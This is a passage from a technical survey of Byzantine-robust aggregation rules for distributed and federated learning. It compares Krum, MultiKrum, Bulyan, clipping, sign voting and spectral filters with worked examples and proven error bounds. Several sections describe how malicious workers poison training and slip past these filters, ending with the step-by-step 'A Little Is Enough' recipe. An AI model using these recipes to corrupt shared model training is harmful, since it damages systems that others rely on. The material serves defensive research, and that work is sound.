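Another approach is to average a group of updates that are close together. The server examines every set of n − f updates and picks the one with the smallest distance between its two most distant members. Farhadkhani and colleagues call this minimum diameter averaging, and they proved that its error is within a factor of two of the best possible, relative to the largest distance between honest updates. With seven workers and f = 2, there are only 21 sets to examine, and the best one consists of the five honest workers. With 100 workers and f = 20, there are about 5 × 10²⁰ sets, which is too many to examine.

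The server could instead pick the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others, which takes little computation but fails against two cooperating attackers. In the example, one attacker can stay at (−10, −10) while the other sends (−65.2, −64.8), which moves the average of all seven updates to exactly (−10, −10). The first attacker's sum is then about 7,260, while the lowest sum among the honest workers is about 8,940, so the server picks the attacker's update.

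The remote attacker is so influential because the distances are squared. With plain distances, the best honest update would have had a total of about 109 and the attacker 156.

Blanchard and colleagues kept the squares and ignored the remote updates instead. Their rule, Krum, takes its name from a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire. It gives each worker i the score

s(i) = the sum of ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖² over the n − f − 2 updates vⱼ nearest to vᵢ

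and outputs the single update with the lowest score. With n = 7 and f = 2, each worker's score covers its three nearest neighbours:

| Update | Krum score |
| --- | --- |
| (1.0, 1.0) | 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.04 |
| (1.0, 0.9) | 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.08 |
| (1.1, 1.0) | 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.08 |
| (0.9, 1.1) | 0.02 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.12 |
| (1.2, 0.8) | 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.18 |
| (−10, −10), twice | 0 + 239.81 + 242 = 481.81 |

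Krum outputs (1.0, 1.0). If one attacker moves to (−65.2, −64.8), the other attacker loses its only close neighbour and its score rises to about 724. The score of (1.0, 1.0) is still 0.04, because the remote attacker is not among its three nearest neighbours.

The same argument works in general. An honest worker has n − f − 1 honest peers, so its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours are no farther away than those peers, and its score is low whatever the attackers do. To be selected, a Byzantine worker needs a score at least as low. At most f − 1 of its nearest neighbours are also Byzantine, so at least n − 2f − 1 are honest, and its update has to be close to theirs.

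The original guarantee requires n > 2f + 2. The server computes the distance between every pair of workers, so the running time is O(n²(d + log n)). A hundred workers have 4,950 pairs, which is manageable, but a federated round with 5,000 phones has about 12.5 million, and each distance requires a pass over all the parameters.

Bareilles and colleagues lowered the upper bound on Krum's κ from 6 to 5.83 times (n − f)/(n − 2f). They also found an example in which Krum does badly, with ten workers and f = 1, where four workers send 1 and six send 0. Krum's output is always some worker's update, so it must be 0 or 1, and here it is 0. If the Byzantine worker is one of the six, the honest mean is 4/9 and the ratio of squared error to variance is 0.8.

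This also makes Krum inefficient when nobody attacks. If 100 workers' gradients each have noise with a standard deviation of 1, their average has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, but Krum's output still has roughly the noise of a single gradient because the server uses the other 99 only to choose which one to output.

### MultiKrum and the proof that it is robust

MultiKrum computes the same scores and averages the q updates with the lowest ones, where q is usually n − f:

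F(v₁, …, vₙ) = (1/q) × the sum of the q updates with the lowest scores

With q = 5, the seven-worker example gives exactly the honest mean, (1.04, 0.96), because the attackers have by far the highest scores. The extra averaging takes almost no computation once the server has computed the distances.

This perfect result is due more to the attack than to the rule. If both attackers send (0.8, 0.8) instead, their scores fall to 0.13, below the 0.18 of the honest worker at (1.2, 0.8). MultiKrum then drops that worker, includes one of the attackers, and outputs (0.96, 0.96). This is 0.08 from the honest mean, slightly farther than the median, which is still (1.0, 0.9). Krum still picks (1.0, 1.0), which is closer than either. A single example cannot rank the rules, which is why researchers prove worst-case bounds.

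In 2017, Blanchard and colleagues gave a short robustness proof for a slower version of MultiKrum, which runs Krum, removes the winner and repeats. The proof covered only large n, and they left the version that computes the scores once as an open problem. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault took up that problem in *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension* (2019), using the older style of definition. Bareilles and colleagues gave the first proof in terms of κ in 2026. They also noted that practitioners had long preferred MultiKrum to Krum, and that several comparisons, including the one in the original Krum paper, had found it more robust and faster to train.

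The proof defines the score s(x) as the average squared distance from x to its n − f nearest updates, counting x itself. This score uses one more neighbour than the 2017 score and works for every f below n/2. Let S be any set of n − f updates, which could be the honest ones. The proof has two main steps.

1. A member of S has a score no higher than its average squared distance to the members of S, since the score uses only the nearest updates. Averaged over all of S, those squared distances come to exactly 2 · var(S). MultiKrum selects the lowest scores, so the average score of the selected updates is also at most 2 · var(S).

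2. The n − f nearest neighbours of any update x must overlap with S in at least n − 2f members. An update with a low score is therefore close to part of S, and hence not too far from its mean. For any positive number a,

‖x − mean(S)‖² ≤ (n − f)/(n − 2f) · [(1 + a) · s(x) + (1 + 1/a) · var(S)]

Averaging this over the selected updates and setting a = 1/√2, which minimizes the result, gives an upper bound of (√2 + 1)² · (n − f)/(n − 2f). This is the new bound for Krum, and it holds for every q, including q = 1.

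To show that a larger q helps, Bareilles and colleagues split the selected updates into those inside S and those outside it. At most f are outside, so they make up at most f/q of the average. This gives a second bound:

κ* ≤ (n − f)/(n − 2f) · [ (√(n − 2f) + √(2f)) / √q + f/q ]²

MultiKrum, which averages the q vectors with the best Krum scores, satisfies the smaller of two bounds, Krum's own and one that depends on q. With n = 10 workers, f = 1 of them Byzantine, and q = 9, the second bound is about 2.6, compared with 6.6 for Krum. A small q brings no provable gain over Krum because the second bound is then the larger one. With 100 workers and f = 10, the second bound is smaller only when q is at least 39. If the Byzantine share is close to zero, q must be at least about 17% of the number of workers.

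For n = 10 and f = 1, the upper bound on κ* is 2.6 for MultiKrum and 6.6 for Krum, but this doesn't prove that MultiKrum is better, because Krum's true κ* could be well below 6.6. The lower bounds that Bareilles and colleagues found are 0.5 for MultiKrum and 0.8 for Krum, so the two ranges overlap. With f = 3, κ* is between 3 and 7.8 for MultiKrum and between 1.3 and 10.2 for Krum, so Krum could even have the better worst case. MultiKrum's upper bound is clearly loose when f is small. At f = 0 and q = n, MultiKrum is the plain average of honest workers and makes no error, but the upper bound is 1.

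The example behind the lower bound for MultiKrum shows how an attacker can exploit MultiKrum. Eight honest workers send 0, a ninth sends −1, and the Byzantine worker sends 0.99. Because the attacker's update is slightly less extreme than the ninth honest worker's, MultiKrum keeps the attacker's and drops the honest one. The output is about 0.11, while the honest mean is about −0.11. Both including the attacker's update and losing the honest one add to this error.

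### A large change in one parameter

A rule based on distances between whole updates has a further weakness in models with many parameters. Honest updates differ a little in every parameter, and over a million parameters these small differences add up to a large distance. An attacker can change a single parameter by that entire distance and still be about as close to the honest updates as they are to each other.

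Suppose a model has a million parameters, and the noise in each one has a standard deviation of 0.001. The squared distance between two honest updates is then about 1,000,000 × 2 × 0.001² = 2. The attacker sends the honest workers' common mean, with 0.9 added to one parameter. The squared distance from this update to each honest update is about 1 + 0.9² = 1.81. The attacker's update is closer to the honest updates than they are to one another, so Krum selects it, even though one parameter is off by 900 standard deviations.

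In general, the attacker can shift one parameter by almost √d standard deviations before the attacker's score rises above the honest ones. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) introduced this attack and reported that it was highly effective in experiments on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. A neural network's loss has many points where training can settle, and an attacker who repeatedly shifts one parameter can steer the model to a bad one. Krum's convergence guarantee does not rule this out, because it only ensures a small gradient, which a useless model can also have.

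The coefficient κ does not reflect the problem because it measures only total distance. In this example, the squared error is 0.81 and the honest variance is 1, so the ratio is 0.81, far below Krum's upper bound. If an error of the same total size were spread evenly over all the parameters, it would be 0.0009 in each, less than the usual noise.

MultiKrum reduces the effect by averaging, but does not remove it. If ten attackers out of 100 workers all add 0.9 to the same parameter and MultiKrum averages 90 updates including theirs, the parameter shifts by 0.1, or 100 standard deviations. The geometric median is also vulnerable, because each honest worker's pull is spread over a million parameters and only a small part of it opposes a shift in any one of them. If a fifth of the workers are Byzantine, they can move that parameter by about 0.26. The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean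 stop the attack because they keep each parameter within the range of its honest values.

Bulyan, which the same 2018 paper proposed, combines the two kinds of filter. In the form that *FedGraM* (2025) describes, it works as follows:

1. Apply a base rule such as Krum to the updates. Move the update closest to its output into a selection set, and repeat with the remaining updates until the set contains n − 2f.

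2. For each parameter, find the median of the selected values and average the n − 4f values closest to it.

With n = 7 workers and f = 1 attacker, Bulyan uses Krum to select five updates, then averages three values for each parameter. If the five values of one parameter are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 500, the median is 1.1, the three values closest to it are 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and the output is their average, 1.1. Krum selected the attacker's update because it looked normal as a whole, but Bulyan then excludes the 500 because it is far from the median for that parameter.

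At least n − 3f of the selected updates are honest, which is more than the n − 4f values that Bulyan averages. A Byzantine value can therefore enter the average only if it is closer to the median than some honest value that Bulyan leaves out. The 2018 paper proved that this reduces the possible shift in one parameter to order σ/√d, the ordinary noise of a single parameter, where σ is the noise of the whole update. In the example with a million parameters, the limit falls from about 1 to the order of 0.001.

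Bulyan needs more workers than Krum or the median. Each of its two steps leaves out 2f values, and it requires n ≥ 4f + 3 so that at least three remain. With 100 workers, it tolerates at most 24 Byzantine ones, compared with 48 for Krum and 49 for the median. It cannot run on the seven-worker example, because tolerating two Byzantine workers requires at least eleven workers in total. Bulyan also averages fewer values as f rises, so more of the gradient noise remains. With 100 workers, it averages 60 values per parameter at f = 10 but only 20 at f = 20. Workers may need larger mini-batches to compensate.

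Chang and colleagues give Bulyan's running time as O(n²d), the same order as Krum's, because the server can reuse the distances from one selection to the next. El-Mhamdi and colleagues proposed multi-Bulyan, a faster-learning version that uses MultiKrum in the selection step. They proved that it trains at (n − f)/n times the speed of averaging, which would be 95% with 5 Byzantine workers out of 100.

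Bulyan's guarantee, like the original one for Krum, depends on the noise being small compared with the gradient. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) points out that this is the only checkable condition behind such proofs. Filtering each parameter also does not help against an attacker who changes many parameters slightly. *A Little Is Enough* (2019) showed that such changes can get past the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan.

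### Norm clipping and sign voting

Norm clipping and sign voting do not try to find the bad updates. They limit how much any one worker can contribute.

Norm clipping shortens every update that is longer than a threshold C to length C, keeps its direction, and averages the results:

F(v₁, …, vₙ) = (1/n) × the sum of vᵢ · min(1, C/‖vᵢ‖)

The honest updates in the example have lengths between 1.35 and 1.49. Clipping at C = 1.5 leaves them unchanged and shortens both attackers' updates from 14.1 to 1.5, making each about (−1.06, −1.06). The average is then (0.44, 0.38), which points in almost exactly the same direction as the honest mean but is only 41% as long.

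Clipping takes O(nd) time and does not compare workers. Together, the f attackers can contribute a vector of length at most fC/n to the average. One malicious phone among 5,000 can contribute at most C/5,000, which may be harmless, but two malicious hospitals out of seven can contribute up to 2C/7, which is a large part of the update, and they can repeat it in every round.

Clipping has no finite κ, because it mixes in the attackers' shortened updates even when all the honest workers send the same vector. The threshold C is also hard to set, because gradients usually shrink during training. A value that barely affects honest updates at the start may later let through an attacker's update ten times as long as the honest ones. Centred clipping limits an update's distance from a reference point instead of its length, but Farhadkhani and colleagues note that it requires advance knowledge of the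 noise.

Sign voting goes further and ignores size altogether. Each worker sends only +1 or −1 for each parameter, and the server returns the majority:

F(v₁, …, vₙ)ₖ = sign of the sum over workers of sign((vᵢ)ₖ)

The model then moves by the same fixed step in every parameter. In the example, the vote is five to two for +1 on both parameters, so the output is (+1, +1). A value of −10 has no more influence than a value of −0.1. Workers also send one bit per parameter instead of the usual 32, since the method was originally designed to save bandwidth.

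Mengoli, Moll and colleagues (2025), in *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote*, analysed the strongest attack on it. Since attackers can send only signs, they can do nothing worse than vote against the true gradient on every parameter. Let p be the probability that an honest worker gets a sign right despite its noise. On average (n − f)p workers vote correctly, and this must be more than n/2, so the method needs

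f/n < 1 − 1/(2p)

If honest workers always vote correctly, the limit on the fraction of Byzantine workers is one half. If they vote correctly with probability p = 0.75, it is one third. For each parameter, p depends on the size of the gradient relative to the noise. If the noise is symmetric with a single peak, Mengoli and colleagues' formula guarantees that p is at least 0.72 when the two are equal, which allows 31% of workers to be Byzantine. When the gradient is a tenth of the noise, the guaranteed p is 0.525 and the limit is below 5%. Near the end of training, when gradients are small, honest workers are right only slightly more than half the time, so a few attackers can decide the vote.

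Their convergence proof avoids this by using mini-batches as large as the total number of rounds, so a run of 10,000 rounds would need 10,000 data points per worker in every round. The proof also assumes that all honest workers estimate the same gradient. If they do not, the vote can be wrong even without an attacker. For example, if three honest workers have a gradient of −0.1 for some parameter and two have +1, the honest mean is 0.34, but the vote is three to two for −1. Like clipping, sign voting has no finite κ, because it outputs 1 even when every honest worker sends 0.5.

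### Comparing the rules

The trimmed mean has the best proven worst case when the Byzantine share is low. With 100 workers and f = 10, its κ is at most 0.84, while κ* is at least 1.2 for Krum and at least 1 for both medians, so the trimmed mean is certainly better than these three rules by this measure. MultiKrum's κ* is between 0.5 and 2.6, so it could be better or worse than the trimmed mean. At a Byzantine share of 30%, the two rules have almost equal upper bounds, 7.9 for the trimmed mean and 7.8 for MultiKrum. Bareilles and colleagues leave the exact κ* of the trimmed mean and both medians as an open problem, so small differences between upper bounds may be due more to the proofs than to the rules.

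The trimmed mean is a sensible first choice for a designer who has a reliable upper bound on f, and it also blocks the attack on a single parameter. MultiKrum is a reasonable alternative with up to a few hundred workers. It keeps or drops each update whole, which preserves the relationships between the update's parameters. The medians are useful when nobody can estimate f, because they don't need it, although they still fail if half the workers are Byzantine. Krum is hard to recommend, because MultiKrum uses the same distances and discards far fewer of the honest workers' updates.

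The table's κ column gives the best upper bounds from the two analyses, first for a Byzantine share of 10% and then for 30%. The MultiKrum bounds use q = n − f. No rule can achieve a κ below 0.125 at 10% or 0.75 at 30%.

| Rule | Largest f with 100 workers | Server time | Upper bound on κ | Typical failure | Best suited to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coordinate-wise median | 49 | O(nd log n) | 5.1; 12.3 | ignores changes that only a minority of workers want | unknown f |
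| Trimmed mean | 49 | O(nd log n) | 0.84; 7.9 | one attacker more than f can move the output anywhere | a reliable, low limit on f |
| Geometric median | 49 | O(nd) per pass | 5.1; 12.3 | sides with the larger of two groups; large shift in one parameter | unknown f, when whole updates matter more than single parameters |
| Krum | 48 | O(n²d) | 6.6; 10.2 | keeps the noise of one worker; large shift in one parameter | use as a step inside Bulyan |
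| MultiKrum | 49 with the 2026 score | O(n²d) | 2.6; 7.8 | keeps an attacker and drops an unusual honest worker | up to a few hundred workers with similar data |
| Bulyan | 24 | O(n²d) | guarantee uses the 2017 definition | too few workers; small shifts in many parameters | few attackers, who may target single parameters |
| Norm clipping | no fixed limit; damage grows with f/n | O(nd) | none | steady pull in the attackers' direction | thousands of workers and a tiny Byzantine share |
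| Sign voting | below 100 · (1 − 1/(2p)) | O(nd) | none | close votes when gradients are small or data differ | slow connections and large mini-batches |

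## Filtering when updates have millions of dimensions

The established rules either measure each update's distance from the others or compare updates one parameter at a time. In a model with millions of parameters, attackers can evade both kinds of rule by sending updates that lie at a typical distance from the honest ones but all deviate in the same direction. Spectral filters are designed to detect that shared direction.

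### An ordinary distance in a shared direction

If each of d parameters has independent noise with standard deviation s, every honest update lies about s√d from the honest mean. In the earlier example with a million parameters and s = 0.001, this distance is about 1, and two honest updates are about 1.41 apart.

Now suppose 10 of 100 workers are Byzantine, and each sends the honest mean plus 0.001 in every parameter. This deviation has length 0.001 × √1,000,000 = 1, so a Byzantine update is as far from the mean as an honest one, and about 1.41 from each honest update. The honest deviations mostly cancel in the average, but the Byzantine ones add up and shift it by 0.1. If the attackers instead pointed their deviations against a gradient of length 0.1, this shift would cancel the gradient.

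In general the shift is (f/n) · s√d. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016) noted in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* that an average can have an error of this order even after the obvious outliers are removed.

The coordinate-wise median does slightly worse than the average here. In each parameter, the ten Byzantine values sit above the middle of the honest ones, so the median of all 100 values has about 50 of the 90 honest values below it instead of 45. With normally distributed noise, that point is 0.14 standard deviations, or 0.00014, above the honest mean. That error is negligible in one parameter, but across a million parameters it has length 0.00014 × 1,000 = 0.14. Across 100 parameters it would be 0.0014. Chang and colleagues give the error as order (f/n) · s√d for the median and s√d for Bulyan. For a spectral filter they give s√(f/n),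 which does not depend on d.

### A shifted mean needs a large variance

To measure how much updates vary in a direction u, where u is a vector of length 1, take the inner product of each update with u. This gives one number per worker, and the variance of those numbers is the variance in direction u. The covariance matrix contains the variances in all directions at once:

C = (1/n) × the sum of (vᵢ − v̄)(vᵢ − v̄)ᵀ over all workers

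where v̄ is the average of all n updates. The variance in direction u is uᵀCu. The direction with the most variance is the top eigenvector of C, and the variance in that direction is the top eigenvalue, λ.

Attackers cannot shift the average far without increasing λ. Let h be the mean of the n − f honest updates and b the mean of the f Byzantine ones. The average of everything is then

v̄ = h + (f/n)(b − h)

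If the attackers have shifted the average by a distance D, then b and h must be nD/f apart. Take u to be the direction from h to b. The variance of a mixture of two groups is the average variance within the groups plus the variance between their means, so

λ ≥ (f/n) · ((n − f)/n) · (nD/f)² = ((n − f)/f) · D²

Rearranged, this limits the damage by a quantity that the server can compute:

D ≤ √(λ · f/(n − f))

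If 10% of the workers are Byzantine, the shift D is at most a third of √λ, where λ is the top eigenvalue, for any number of parameters. In the example with a million parameters, the honest updates have a variance of about 0.011 in their most variable direction. The attack raises the top eigenvalue to about 0.09, eight times that variance. The attackers could make themselves harder to detect by choosing ten perpendicular directions, but the shift would fall from 0.1 to about 0.03 because their deviations would no longer add up in one direction.

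### The filter, step by step

The 2016 paper turned this observation into an algorithm. Earlier methods had been either too slow to compute or subject to an error that grew with d. The Tukey median, for example, is a robust generalisation of the median to many dimensions, but computing it is NP-hard. The basic filter works as follows:

1. Compute the average and the covariance matrix of the remaining updates.
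2. Find the top eigenvalue λ and its eigenvector u.
3. If λ is below a threshold, stop and return the average.
4. Otherwise give each update the score (u · (vᵢ − v̄))², remove the updates with the highest scores, and return to step 1.

A softer version reduces the weight of high-scoring updates instead of removing them. Either way, the server must find a new direction in each round, because attackers may have placed outliers along more than one.

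A case with two parameters and ten workers shows the arithmetic. Two honest workers send each of (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), so their mean is (0, 0) and their variance is 1 in every direction. Two Byzantine workers send (3, 4). The average of all ten is (0.6, 0.8), and the covariance matrix is

C = [2.24, 1.92; 1.92, 3.36]

Its top eigenvector is (0.6, 0.8), which points straight at the attackers, and λ is 4.8. The scores are:

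| Update, sent by two workers each | Projection on (0.6, 0.8) | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (3, 4) | 5 | 16 |
| (−1, −1) | −1.4 | 5.76 |
| (1, −1) | −0.2 | 1.44 |
| (−1, 1) | 0.2 | 0.64 |
| (1, 1) | 1.4 | 0.16 |

Removing the two updates with a score of 16 brings λ down to 1 and the average back to (0, 0). The honest workers at (−1, −1) score 5.76 mainly because the attackers have pulled the average away from them, so a server that removed everything above 5 at once would discard their updates too. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, found that measuring from the median of the projections works better than measuring from their average. Here the median is 0.2, which raises the attackers' score to 23 and lowers the score of (−1, −1) to 2.6.

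The proofs for honest updates of bounded variance use a random cutoff. The server draws a number between zero and the highest score and removes every update that scores above it, so an update's chance of removal is proportional to its score. In the example, this always removes both attackers and, on average, one honest worker. When λ is far above its honest value, Byzantine updates must account for most of the total score, so on average the filter removes more Byzantine workers than honest ones. By the same inequality as before, removing a share q of the honest updates moves their mean by at most √(q/(1 − q)) times their largest standard deviation in any direction, so losing a few does limited harm.

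The threshold is harder to choose because it depends on the variance of the honest updates, and the server doesn't know which updates are honest. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) reports a usual range of √20 (about 4.5) to 9 times the honest updates' largest variance. In the example with a million parameters, the lower threshold is about 0.05 and catches the attack, while the upper one is about 0.10 and lets it through.

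### From theory to experiments

The original filter needed far too many samples and removed too few points to be useful. Diakonikolas and colleagues reported in 2017 that a naive implementation removed no outliers in many realistic cases. They reduced the number of samples required and tuned the cutoff automatically until the filter discarded between 0.5 and 1.5 times the assumed share of outliers.

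They then tested the filter on artificial data with 100 to 400 dimensions and 10% outliers. The errors of the geometric median and of simple pruning grew with the dimension, while the filter's average was almost identical to the average of the clean samples. A second test used genetic data from 1,387 Europeans, which produce a rough map of Europe when plotted along their two most variable directions. Added outliers destroyed the map. The filter largely restored it, but also removed some genuine samples from Eastern Europe and from Turkey, which had only four people in the dataset.

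*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) applies the filter to whole training runs. It filters data points instead of workers, but the mathematics is the same, with one gradient per data point. Sever trains a model on all the data, computes each data point's gradient at the finished model, removes the points whose gradients have the largest squared projections on the top direction, and trains again. Filtering only at the end of training takes less computation than filtering at every step, and the guaranteed bound on the size of the final model's gradient does not depend on d.

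In Sever's main experiment, a spam classifier learned from 4,137 emails with 5,116 features each. With 1% of the data corrupted, Sever's test error was at most 7.3% across 96 versions of the attack. The error reached between 13.4% and 20.5% with other defences, and was 3% without corruption. On a drug-design task with 10% corruption, Sever had a mean squared error of 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the alternatives and 1.23 on clean data.

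One of the alternatives differed from Sever only in scoring gradients by their total distance from the mean, rather than their distance along a particular direction, and it removed the farthest ones. The corrupted points' distances fell well within the range of the genuine points' distances. In the drug-design experiments, most of the alternatives did worse than no defence because they removed mostly good data, which increased the share of bad data.

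Sever sometimes needed more rounds than expected. With 3% corruption and two rounds of removal, 6 of 48 attacks caused a much higher error, up to 13.5%. Some of the corrupted emails were classified correctly at first, so their gradients were zero and they had no effect on the covariance. They began to increase the error only after Sever removed the other corrupted emails. A third round reduced the error to 7.4% or less for all six attacks.

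### Total variance or variance in one direction

The robustness coefficient κ measures a rule's squared error relative to the total variance of the honest updates, which is 1 in the example with a million parameters. This total grows with d, so the median's error can grow with √d even though its bound on κ does not depend on d.

*On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* uses a stricter yardstick, under the name (f, κ)-robust averaging:

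‖F(v₁, …, vₙ) − mean(S)‖² ≤ κ · λ(S)

where λ(S) is the largest variance of the updates in S in any single direction. Since λ(S) is never more than the total variance, a rule that meets this condition also meets the older one with the same κ. The paper's own rule, which averages the n − f updates whose largest variance is smallest, achieves a κ of order f/n. The upper bounds for the coordinate-wise and geometric medians have an extra factor of d.

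The largest variance in any direction is a stricter measure than the total variance, but how much stricter depends on how honest updates vary. If they vary equally in a million independent directions, the largest variance is a millionth of the total. If they differ mainly in one direction, for example because half the hospitals have older patients, the two measures are almost equal and spectral filtering has little advantage. The lower bound of f/(n − 2f) on κ applies to both measures, because the example that proves it has only one dimension.

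The number of workers also limits the gain. The deviations of n − f updates from their mean span at most n − f − 1 directions, so at least one direction contains 1/(n − f − 1) or more of the total variance. With 90 honest workers, that share is at least 1/89. In the example, this is a variance of at least about 0.011, although the underlying noise has a variance of only 0.000001 in each direction. The practical gain in squared error is therefore at most a factor of 89 rather than a million.

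The statistical literature mostly avoids this limit by assuming more samples than dimensions. To estimate the true mean with an error that does not depend on the dimension d, the 2017 analysis requires on the order of (n/f) · d · log d samples, and its experiments used 1,000 samples per dimension. For a million parameters and 10% corruption, that is more than a hundred million updates per round, which no federated system has. With fewer workers, a spectral filter can still keep its output close to the average of the honest updates, but that average is a noisy estimate of the gradient.

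### Divide-and-conquer filtering

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, adapted the spectral filter to federated learning. Their divide-and-conquer rule avoids working with all d parameters at once:

1. Choose b parameters at random, and ignore the rest for now.
2. Centre the shortened updates and find their top direction.
3. Score each worker by its squared projection on that direction, and keep all but the c · f highest scorers, where c is a constant close to 1.
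4. Repeat with other random parameters if desired, and average the full updates of the workers that survived every repetition.

The experiments used b = 10,000 and a single repetition. If an attack is spread evenly over a million parameters, a random sample of 10,000 contains about 1% of the attack and 1% of the noise, so the attack stands out almost as clearly as before. The rule is much weaker against a change in a single parameter, because the sample includes that parameter only 1% of the time. Ten repetitions would raise this to just under 10%.

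The analysis shows that the filter reliably separates honest updates from Byzantine ones if the squared distance between the two groups' means is at least 6n/f times the largest variance in any direction. With 20% Byzantine workers, the means must be about 5.5 standard deviations apart. Attackers who stay just inside that distance can still shift the average by up to 1.1 standard deviations.

In experiments with 20% Byzantine workers who could see every honest update, the strongest attack on the best older rule reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 36.8 percentage points. The strongest attack on divide-and-conquer, which Shejwalkar and Houmansadr designed specifically to defeat that rule, reduced accuracy by 6.1 points. The workers in these experiments all had similar data. On FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset divided by writer, an attack reduced accuracy from 86.6% to 7.3% because the honest updates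 no longer pointed in a common direction. Attackers who could not see the honest updates reduced accuracy by at most 12.7 points.

### The cost for large models

A covariance matrix for a million parameters has 10¹² entries, which take up four terabytes at 32-bit precision. Finding its top eigenvector exactly takes on the order of d³ operations, where d is the number of parameters, and the server has to repeat this after every removal. These memory and compute requirements are the usual reason given for calling spectral filtering impractical for neural networks.

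When there are fewer workers (n) than parameters (d), the server can avoid building the full d × d covariance matrix. It can instead compute the n × n table of inner products between the centred updates, which has the same non-zero eigenvalues. For 100 workers this table has 10,000 entries, and computing it takes O(n²d) operations, the same order as Krum. This computation becomes an obstacle when n is also large, as with thousands of phones or when filtering individual data points.

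Some implementations save memory by cutting each update into chunks of 1,000 parameters and filtering each chunk separately. This loses the dimension-free guarantee, because attackers can make the largest undetected shift in every chunk. A model with 262,000 parameters has 262 chunks, and equal errors in all of them combine into a total error √262, or about 16, times as large as the error in one chunk. The HiDRA attack exploits this and also places its updates just below the filter's threshold.

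Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025) proposed RandEigen in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*. It uses neither chunks nor thresholds. It multiplies every update by the same random matrix, which shortens the updates to a length proportional to log d and roughly preserves the distances between them. With the paper's settings, a million parameters become about 1,400 numbers. The server estimates the top eigenvector of the shortened updates' covariance matrix by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by that matrix. It removes workers at random, with probabilities based on their scores, and stops when the top eigenvalue has settled, among other conditions. It then averages the remaining workers' original, full-length updates. The running time is about nd, ignoring logarithmic factors.

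Their tests on MNIST used 100 workers, 20 of them Byzantine in the attacked runs:

| Rule | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under HiDRA | Seconds per round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average | 94.5% | 10.0% | under 0.01 |
| Filtering in chunks | 93.0% | 9.8% | about 37 |
| RandEigen | 94.5% | 93.4% | 2.1 to 2.5 |

RandEigen also took under two seconds per round to combine updates from 20 workers for BERT, a language model with about 130 million parameters. Lee and colleagues describe it as the first rule with both this speed and a near-optimal error bound, though the 2019 survey *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* had already cited work by Dong, Hopkins and Li on fast robust mean estimation.

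The experiments are better evidence for RandEigen than the theorem is. The theorem requires a Byzantine share below 1/12, and at that share its error bound is 116 times the standard deviation of the honest updates in the direction where they vary most. The bound also gets worse as the Byzantine share falls, which cannot reflect RandEigen's real behaviour. With 100 workers and a total honest standard deviation of 1, the bound is at least 12, compared with about 2.2 for the coordinate-wise median.

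Other recent work also shortens the updates before comparing them. *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning* (2026) uses a sparse random projection, computes a reliability weight for each worker from the short vectors, and applies the weights to the full updates. *Spectral Sentinel* (2025) used a compressed summary of the covariance matrix to reduce the memory for one image model from 8.1 gigabytes to 260 megabytes. It added 6.8 seconds per round, compared with 14.7 for the geometric median. Simple rules are still faster on small problems. In *SpectralKrum*'s (2025) tests, Krum took 7 milliseconds per round, MultiKrum took 8, and the coordinate-wise median took 29, while the paper's own spectral method was the slowest rule tested.

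Chang and colleagues instead reduced the dimension by changing what the workers send. In their system, Cronus, each worker trains its own model and sends that model's predictions on a shared public dataset. The server filters and averages these predictions, and the workers use the result to improve their models. Because the filtered vectors are only as long as a model's output, the server can run the exact spectral method. No attack they tried reduced accuracy by more than about two percentage points. Cronus requires a suitable public dataset, but the data need no labels.

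## Small biased updates that pass the filter

All the rules so far combine the n updates from each round without using information from earlier rounds. Attackers can exploit this by staying within the spread of honest updates and pushing in the same direction every time. Suppose the filtered output has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in some parameter, and attackers add a bias of 0.1, which is far too small to detect in one round. Over 10,000 rounds, the noise mostly cancels and its sum grows to only about 0.1 × √10,000 = 10, while the bias adds up to 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000.

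The honest gradient counteracts the drift because it grows as the model moves away from the optimum. Training settles where the gradient and the bias cancel, so a small bias does the most harm where the loss is flat. With a bias of 0.1 and a loss of ½θ², the gradient is θ and training settles 0.1 away from the optimum. With a flatter loss of 0.005θ², the gradient is 0.01θ and training settles 10 away.

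### How far an attacker can go unnoticed

*A Little Is Enough* turned this idea into a recipe in 2019. Its attack on the trimmed mean tries to make the attackers' value the median of each parameter, with the help of a few honest workers who happen to lie even farther out:

1. Compute how many honest workers the attackers need on their side for a majority: k = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f.
2. Find the z for which a normal distribution has a share of (n − k)/n below z standard deviations.
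3. Estimate the mean and standard deviation of each parameter, and have every Byzantine worker send the mean plus z standard deviations.

With 24 of 50 workers corrupt, k is 26 − 24 = 2. The share is 48/50 = 0.96, which gives z = 1.75. If two honest values lie beyond that value, the other 24 lie below it, so the 25th and 26th of the 50 sorted values both come from attackers, who therefore set the median.

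The figure of 1.75 is slightly optimistic because the formula divides by all 50 workers, although only the 26 honest ones can lie beyond the attackers. At z = 1.75, only one of them would on average. Dividing by 26 gives a z of about 1.43.

When all workers draw on the same kind of data, the attackers can estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest updates without seeing them, because the corrupted workers can compute honest updates of their own.

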